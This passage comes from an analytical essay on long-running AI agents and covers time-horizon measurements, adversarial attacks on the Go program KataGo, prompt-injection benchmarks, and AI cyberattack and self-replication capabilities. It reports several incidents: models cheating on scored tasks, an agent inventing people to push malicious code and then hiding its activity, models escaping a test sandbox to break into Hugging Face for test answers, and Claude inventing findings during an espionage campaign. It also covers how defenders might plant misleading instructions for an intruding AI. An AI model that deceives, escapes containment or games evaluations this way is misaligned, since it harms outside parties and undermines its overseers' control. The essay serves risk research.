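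*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that many of their human times are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that adjusting human times for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

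Cheating made an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR (2026) also says the measurement depended heavily on how it handled such attempts. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help, but according to its title, the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

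According to METR, the horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent might complete a week of human work in a day, before any 30-day permission lapses. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR's own example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault, so its tasks can include obstacles that appear only after a lot of progress. But Ord points out that the original tasks had loose limits on resources and involved no other agents. Those tasks therefore leave out two of the late obstacles that the bookkeeping agent met, exhausted budgets and people who react.

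Horizons are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and nine minutes.

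Some of this gap comes from differences other than length. Real tasks are messier, with vaguer goals and more dependence on what colleagues know. Naam discusses the objection that some of them may be impossible. The new parts of METR's November update are also consistent with the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task asked models to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the results useful. An agent that works alone for a month has to make many judgements about what is useful, and a bad one may not cause trouble until much later.

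### Bringing late obstacles into training

Trainers could let one run reach step 1,900, save a copy of the environment and the agent's record, and start many 200-step episodes from there. An obstacle that always appears at step 2,000 would then be in every episode instead of none. The obstacle whose chance grows with the steps taken would appear in 14.5% of episodes, up from 0.8%. An obstacle with the same chance at every step would appear in 9.5% of episodes wherever they started.

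Starting from such a copy also saves money. Running 64 attempts from step 1,900 takes 14,700 steps, including the first 1,900, while running all 64 from the beginning takes 134,400. But a saved run contains the mistakes of the model that produced it. As the model improves, it makes different mistakes, so the trainer needs new copies that contain them. A single long run also gives all 64 attempts the same history, so the trainer needs many long runs to get variety.

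Another remedy is to speed up the environment's clock. Suppose an obstacle depends on elapsed time and appears after 2,000 steps on average. If the clock runs ten times as fast, the average falls to 200 steps, and 63% of 200-step episodes contain the obstacle. This works well for certificates, leases and monthly budgets. It doesn't help with the duplicated payment unless the environment also includes the transactions that would reveal the error. Someone also has to write or simulate any reaction from a supplier.

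A trainer can also lengthen episodes with compaction, the summarising that helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Wolfe quotes GLM-5.2's developers, who explain that compaction splits a very long attempt into several pieces, and that the number and length of these pieces vary widely between attempts at the same task. This makes attempts awkward to compare as a group, so the developers replaced GRPO with single attempts and a value model.

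Training with compaction gives a model practice at deciding what to write down, which it will need in long runs. But repeated summaries can also create obstacles late in a run by dropping details. If each summary keeps a particular detail 95% of the time, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. The bookkeeping agent's latest summary might show that the agent recorded the customer's payment but not that it did so twice.

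Patel's essay suggests learning from real work. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a full week and then get a thumbs up or down from that person. If the week went well, the developer would train the original model to match the predictions of the model that has the week's experience. This needs no automatic grader, and obstacles that appear late in a run would come up as often as they do in real work.

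The method has a weakness when the model being trained makes an error. The rest of the attempt then follows from that error, down a path the more experienced version would never have taken and can provide little guidance on. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the experienced version rewrites the attempt from the error onwards. That would teach the model to correct an error immediately, but not necessarily to trace one it made three weeks earlier.

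### Whether skill at short lengths extends to long ones

None of these remedies would be necessary if practice on short episodes were enough, and METR's trend offers some support for the idea that it is. The leading horizon grew about fortyfold between March 2025 and November 2026, from an hour to a working week. If training episodes didn't lengthen nearly as much, then much of the ability must have carried over from shorter tasks. Deep Research would be one example, if Nathan Lambert is right in guessing that OpenAI got its long runs by training on shorter tasks. But companies may also have trained on much longer episodes during those 20 months, and the trend is consistent with both explanations.

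However, a remark by Dario Amodei adds to Patel's doubts about whether skill carries over from short tasks to long ones. Amodei distinguished the context length a company trains a model at from the length it serves the model at, meaning how much text the model handles in use. If a company trains at a small length and serves at a long one, he said, "maybe you get these degradations".

The remark applies most directly to an agent that keeps its whole record in its context. An agent that uses compaction can take 2,000 steps without having more text in its context than it had in training. It would avoid the degradation Amodei described but would still face obstacles that no training episode was long enough to contain. A company could also train on very long documents and remove the degradation without giving the model any practice at noticing when its own earlier mistake is causing trouble.

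Zhao proposes an experiment that could separate these problems by giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors in some runs to see whether the agent recovers. A company could also use it to compare two copies of a model, one trained only on 200-step episodes and the other also on 2,000-step ones. If both copies failed at the same rate per step after step 200, and recovered equally often from errors planted much earlier, short episodes would be enough for tasks of that type. If the first copy's failure rate rose soon after step 200 and the second's didn't, adding more short environments would be the wrong way to prepare agents for long runs.

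## What adversaries found in superhuman Go programs

An agent on a long run may also meet someone trying to make it fail. The best evidence on how well thorough training holds up against such an opponent comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human player, learned from tens of millions of games. Researchers then trained another program to beat it. That program won almost every game against KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs.

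### How KataGo learns by playing itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo learns from random play, without any human games:

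1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search looks ahead from the current position, adding one new position at a time.
3. KataGo chooses among the moves that the search examined most. The same program plays both sides.
4. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game.

Because the search plays better than the network alone, the network always has something better to imitate. At each step the search follows the move with the highest priority:

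priority = value + 1.1 × probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

The value is the average estimated result after the move, and a visit is one occasion on which the search examines a move. After 1,000 visits to other moves, an untried move that the network gives a probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.35. A move with a probability of 0.01% gets a bonus of 0.0035, so the search probably won't try it. This is efficient, and it gives KataGo a great deal of practice in the positions that good players reach, but much less in positions that arise only when somebody plays strangely.

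Wu did add some variety to training. Random noise makes up a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each full search, and the rules and board size vary between games. This resembles domain randomization in robotics. But the noise affects one move at a time, so a position that takes dozens of unusual moves to build would still hardly ever come up.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

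Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a version of KataGo trained on 56.6 million games. They froze its weights and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the weights. It started from random play, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

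A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until the result was settled, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. But the rule created a new weakness, because another adversary learned to set up positions where passing was the only safe choice.

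The adversary trained against the patched program found a weakness that is much harder to fix. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't try to. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

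More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The table shows how often the adversary beat KataGo without the added passing rule.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human when it examines more than 128 positions per move. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

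A Go expert on the research team took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten when it examined 1,600 positions, but it chose correctly in eight when it examined 500,000. An adversary trained against more search still won some games, using traps that KataGo had to see further ahead to avoid. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million positions per move, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary facing less search.

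The attack also worked on two programs the adversary had never played, both of which the best human players almost never beat. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a customised KataGo unconnected to the team. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough that a human professional would almost never lose. In a game against KataGo searching 100,000 positions per move, Pelrine had built the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122, but KataGo didn't resign until move 210.

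### Why tens of millions of games left a gap

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the LessWrong thread *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. The easiest way for it to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group has ends, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and rates the ring as safe.

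Wu is more than 70% confident that something like this is happening. The main evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits a troublesome position to break the ring but leaves the rest of the fight unchanged.

Large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Wu adds in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that when a ring does occur, it often survives anyway, so the wrong count does no harm. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to learn a harder way of counting.

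This differs from never having met an obstacle. Even if a dangerous ring occurred in one game in a million, 56.6 million games would include about 57. Because rings had appeared more than once, they would not have added to the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, and a developer who relied on that estimate would have concluded that KataGo's training covered them.

Self-play may have made the problem worse. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. If both sides evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the mistake goes unpunished. Agentic training could have a similar weakness when one model generates the environments and a closely related model trains in them.

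KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, so people had years to find this attack. Wu had noticed a couple of years earlier that programs of this type misjudged rings. But Wang and colleagues know of nobody who used the weakness to win before their adversary did. To exploit it, a player also has to get KataGo to build the ring, which ordinary play almost never requires.

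### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when it examined only 32 positions per move. This is what we would expect if the coverage view is right, since a small amount of targeted practice had dealt with a known obstacle.

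But Wang and colleagues continued training their adversary against the improved network, and the adversary won 47% of games when the network examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences: more practice on chosen positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network.

| KataGo's defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
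|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on chosen positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on chosen positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
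| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries but did not reliably beat the ninth. A separately trained adversary also beat it in most games at 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% as much computation as had gone into KataGo. Over the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

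The third defence used a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but one trained through self-play also lost to rings. This weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on the design, though not the part about how rarely rings occur. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, playing at about the level of the best humans. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of the two designs that resisted a set of ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

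KataGo's public training run switched to transformers in August 2026 and has now produced 106 million games. The strength ratings on its website come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't show whether the new networks still misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones.

The variants of the ring attack look alike to a person, and a defence that works against one works against the others, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately. Whether its training covered "the same kind of obstacle" therefore depends on whether the variants are grouped by how they look to a person or by what the network has to learn separately. The robotics results and the transfer experiments gave some support to the idea that practice on some obstacles of a kind prepares a model for the rest. Hundreds of thousands of practice games prepared KataGo only partly for the remaining variants.

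The defences did make attacks harder. The 4% in the table is far below the original 97.3% at the same amount of search, and Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might make a successful attack take too much computation to find. But for the coverage view to hold, developers need a way to find the gaps before somebody uses them, and ordinary training didn't provide one in this case.

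### Chance obstacles and adaptive obstacles

Chance obstacles, such as an expired login or a full disk, occur regardless of what the agent is bad at. Adaptive obstacles are ones that somebody chooses or changes because of how the agent behaves. Coverage measured in ordinary use is a good guide to chance obstacles but can be a very poor guide to adaptive ones.

Suppose an agent fails in one situation out of 100,000. If it meets 200 chance obstacles in a run, it has a 0.2% chance of failing. An opponent who has a copy of the agent and tests it in a million random situations has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one failure, and can then try to create that situation in every run. Reducing the agent's failure rate tenfold would cut the risk from chance obstacles tenfold, but the opponent could make up for it with ten times as many tests.

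An opponent that learns as it searches needs fewer tests than one that guesses at random. The Go adversary played about 1.01 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. It still used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, mostly to run KataGo with a lot of search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation and looks for situations that defeat a trained agent without training an adversary.

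The distinction affects the second step of the argument about danger, which assumes that a system pursuing a harmful plan would meet mostly familiar kinds of obstacles. That may be true of the software it uses, but people trying to stop it would have a reason to look for whatever its training had missed.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

The Go adversary had advantages that few real-world opponents have. It played a million games against a target that never changed, and each game had a clear result. A company's security team may see a particular AI system only once and may not know which model it is. The team can't replay the intrusion repeatedly to learn what would have confused the system.

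However, AI companies run a very large number of copies of the same model, and its weights may stay the same for months. Anyone who can use or download the model can test it for weaknesses. Pelrine needed only the adversary's game records to beat a program that the team had never trained against. Finding the attack took much more effort than using it or passing it on.

Most real obstacles also don't adapt to exploit an agent's weaknesses. A version conflict, for example, doesn't get worse because an agent handles it badly. Nearly all the problems an agent meets in ordinary office work will be of this type, so we can infer little from the Go results about how often it will fail there.

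An agent can also retreat, whereas a Go player has to move, pass or resign. If a website blocks the agent, it can try another one, ask a person for help or come back tomorrow. But it can only retreat in time if it notices that something is wrong. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning usually stayed above 99% until it was too late, so an option to withdraw would not have helped. An agent that has entered a trap on a company's network might likewise see only successful commands.

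KataGo also can't learn between games while its weights are frozen. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. A language model can read such a warning, or write one for itself after a failure, and use it in the same run. If it adapts well, it might fall for a trick once and then avoid the variants. This is the best argument in the Go results for the third view, because once an opponent looks for gaps, how quickly a system learns from a single loss matters more than how much it practised beforehand.

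### Opponents that AI agents meet

Several real obstacles do adapt, at different speeds. Banks update their fraud detection as they confirm new cases, so a method that worked last month may stop working. This affects the next attempt more than the current one. Website operators change their bot-blocking rules when they see new patterns of automated traffic, and a site may give a suspicious visitor a harder test during the same visit. Human defenders can respond fastest and most freely. They can close an account, change passwords, disconnect a machine, or leave it running and watch what the intruder does. Most don't have a copy of the agent to experiment on, but unlike a login page, they can guess what the agent is trying to do.

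*AutoDojo* (2026) tests how agents cope with prompt injection when the attacker adapts to the defence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the agent will follow them. One common defence is a detector that looks for malicious text. *AutoDojo* tests a defence by repeatedly rewriting the hidden instructions without changing their meaning, building on the versions that get through. If a developer trains the detector on these attacks, the benchmark runs the same process against the new detector, so the attacker always adapts last, as the Go adversary did.

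The defences CaMeL and ROPE held up best in these tests. They restrict where each piece of information in an agent's action may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a developer could require that the account number for a payment come from the user's own request, so that an email could not change it, however cleverly it was worded. The benchmark reports results without repeated runs or confidence intervals, on the grounds that a single success is enough to show what an attacker can do. That is reasonable for testing whether a defence can fail, but it makes small differences between defences hard to interpret.

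A restriction of this type, like the rule that stopped KataGo from passing, can defeat an attack completely without the agent learning anything. It can also hinder the agent, as that rule did. For example, an agent that can act only on its user's words can't pay an invoice whose account number appears only in an email.

Prompt injection could also protect people from a hostile AI system. Defenders could leave misleading instructions on a network for an intruding agent to read, and an agent trained on documents that nobody had tampered with might follow them.

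But in these experiments, the advantage goes to whichever side can search for weaknesses in a fixed opponent. An AI system that can practise on a copy of a bank's fraud detector would have the same advantage over the detector that the adversaries had over KataGo.

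## What dangerous autonomy demands and how much of it is familiar

The argument about danger holds only if a system pursuing a harmful plan would mostly meet the kinds of obstacles that agentic training covers. Whether it would depends on what the plan requires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself and spreads without human help, into making money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures. Many harmful plans would also involve breaking into other people's systems and dealing with people who might object. Some of these tasks resemble training far more closely than others.

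### Getting into systems

Breaking into software is the task most like training, because a model can practise on private copies of the software. Ordinary programming also teaches much of the skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, thinks attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

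AISI gives models self-contained security tasks and estimates how long each would take an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

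AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack in many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network that takes 32 steps and an industrial control system that takes seven. In spring 2026 Mythos Preview completed the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network in three of ten. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting through nearly all of the corporate network.

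The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on harder material. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Irregular also gave both models 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

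Irregular had graded those challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Sol's success rate rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% on Easy to 17% on Hard. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. The grades were therefore a poor guide to how often the models succeeded, except at the Elite level. Astra did not beat any fully hardened target.

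Models can also find weaknesses that people have overlooked. AISI reports that in a separate experiment a model found, for under £150, a way for an ordinary user of a real computing system to reach other users' data. The attack required five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The steps may have been familiar to the model, but it had to work out the combination itself.

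### Money and computing power

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests some of the abilities an AI system needs to replicate itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o already did well on AISI's tasks on obtaining computing power, while their results on other replication tasks varied more. Renting a server mostly involves web forms, command lines and error messages, which are common in training. But a provider may also ask for a payment card or proof of identity, and the cloned websites used in training seldom include such checks.

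A system could avoid the checks by stealing computing power. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Symantec found an agent that hijacks other people's AI models. Its makers designed it to run a whole cyberattack without human intervention, but this doesn't show that it can do so.

Earning money is less like what systems are trained to do, because Dwarkesh Patel thinks founding a business and trading profitably are among the kinds of work that nobody can replay for training. A system that steals computing power needs less money, but the owners of the computers have a reason to look for it.

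### Staying in operation

The technical side of replication is within reach of current models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can break into simple targets and set up working copies there. Leading models completed the same steps much more often. However, a leading model usually runs on its company's servers without access to its own weights, so it would have to steal them before it could copy itself.

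Keeping a copy running is ordinary system administration until somebody tries to remove it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduces a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services the agent has deployed. This is harder than running services on a server nobody touches, but an agent can learn the pattern of an automated process, while a human administrator can change tactics after seeing what the agent did last time.

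In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Models that showed such behaviour in laboratories typically failed in basic ways or were easy to detect. Task length has since become less of a barrier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take people weeks, far beyond GPT-5's time horizon. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person a working week, although a system operating for months also has to deal with obstacles that arise late.

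Models have improved much less at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra scored 100% in the test suite's other two categories, attacking simulated networks and exploiting software flaws.

### Dealing with people

Agents are much less familiar with suspicious strangers than with the co-operative people in their training environments. AISI's *Incident Report* gives a rare example of agents meeting such a stranger. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on security challenges, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In ten of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs.

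In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

This looks like the troubleshooting routine applied to a person, but a maintainer who has caught one false identity will examine the next more closely. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

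AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. Nearly all of the actions came from one model, and most were part of a single sustained effort. They show that such an agent can fail when people are alert, but not how often it would.

### Security results beside ARC-AGI-3 scores

In spring 2026 several models were good at attacking simulated networks but could do almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3. The table combines results from AISI and Irregular with scores from ARC Prize's standard harness. The results on AISI's expert-level tasks come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

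| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Security results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | below 0.5% | 48.6% on expert-level tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | below 0.5% | 71.4% on expert-level tasks; corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 27% on CyScenarioBench |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 59% on CyScenarioBench |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One of them, in January 2026, was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The outside system may have been easy to enter, but the near-zero score didn't mean that the model was harmless.

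Such incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found no others as serious.

The results are stronger evidence that a model can attack well despite a low ARC-AGI-3 score than that it can do so without adapting on the spot. The standard harness discarded the models' reasoning between moves, so GPT-5.5's score may greatly understate its ability to work out unfamiliar rules. The attacks may also have required some adaptation.

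Astra was far better than Sol at ARC-AGI-3 and at long attack scenarios, but no better at evading detection. This suggests that a high ARC-AGI-3 score is also a poor guide to how well a model would do against defenders, though the evidence is weak because the evasion tests were part of a suite of only 22 challenges.

### What AI did unaided in real intrusions

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude examined networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted stolen data by its value to the spies.

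People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Those few minutes mattered because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it has little to do with unfamiliar rules. Trying a password before reporting it is the last step of the troubleshooting routine, and a developer can easily train a model to do it. The campaign also relied mostly on existing open-source tools, which is further evidence that its work was largely familiar.

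Ten months later, AI models carried out an intrusion that no one had directed. OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a benchmark of cyberattack skills. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, then broke into its production systems and obtained answers from its database.

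OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced attacks within the test, but they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Along the way, they used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services and stored data in one of them, a small example of an AI system obtaining computing resources without permission.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion at the company as AI-run from end to end and reports more than 17,000 events in the attack log. People were involved only in stopping it. Language models that sort the company's security alerts helped to flag the activity, which had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff then removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. They found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

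The flaws were new, so the models could not have memorised how to exploit them. But they may have practised on many flaws of the same kind, which would make this work familiar under the middle reading of coverage. The intrusion ended because defenders noticed it, not because the models met a technical obstacle they couldn't understand. We also can't tell from the outcome what Sol would have achieved alone, because the prototype took part.

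Criminals have since done something similar on purpose. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that Google reported in November 2026. Google says such tools can succeed on their own but give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces.

### What the exercises leave out

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI points out that they also have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. A model can therefore make hundreds of clumsy guesses and still complete the exercise.

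Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time on an unmonitored network. On a defended network, each step might also have a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack immediately. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is then 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the overall success rate falls from 60% to about 12%. If the defenders take a day to respond, a fast attack may finish before they act, and the alerts lower the success rate much less.

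Failure also matters less in an exercise because the tester can restore the network and let the model try again. One unfamiliar obstacle can end a real operation. An agent that misunderstands an approval rule might lock the only account it controls, and one that guesses wrong about an administrator might trigger a search of the whole network. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges, which should make their results more informative about such cases.

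### How much many attempts help

An attacker with many copies of a model doesn't need any one copy to be reliable. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Running that many attempts can be cheap. The Decoder reports that one long attempt at an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts would cost between $119 and $8,500, though the cheaper models are weaker.

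The 87% figure assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but copies of the same model have the same gaps in their training. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt against 10% of targets and can never beat the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is only about 10%, because no copy can beat the other 90% of targets.

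GPT-6 Astra's results on CyScenarioBench show a little of this. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and never solved the other. If it had a 59% chance of success on every attempt at every scenario, five attempts at a scenario would almost always be enough to solve it at least once.

An attacker who will accept any target can avoid much of the problem. In the example, one attempt on each of 100 separately chosen targets brings the chance of at least one success back to 87%. Many copies are therefore more useful for stealing computing power from anyone who has it than for breaking into one particular bank.

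Defenders also link attempts. If they recognise the attack after ten attempts and block the rest, the chance of success falls to 18%. A company that hosts the model can stop every copy at once by closing the accounts, as Anthropic did with the spying group's. Closing accounts can't stop copies of an open model running on other people's machines.

Attempts can also build on one another. In AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Keeping partial progress can matter more than having many copies. If a plan has four stages, each with a 38% chance of success, a complete run succeeds about 2% of the time, and at least one of five complete runs succeeds about 10% of the time. A system that can instead try each stage up to five times without losing its progress completes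 the plan about 68% of the time.

Running many copies of an AI doesn't help much with plans that allow almost no retries. For example, a failed attempt to seize control of a government would change how everyone involved behaves, so the next attempt would start from a worse position.

### Why METR rated current risk as low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with harmful aims their developer didn't intend) is unlikely. It bases this on claims about what the models can do covertly, how well training has shaped their behaviour and how well safeguards would contain a failure. Anthropic thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, it thinks catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

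METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

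The review supports the view that models still lack some ability, and that this limits how dangerous they are. The missing ability could be adapting on the spot, but it could also be evasion or careful checking, and a company can build environments to train the last two.
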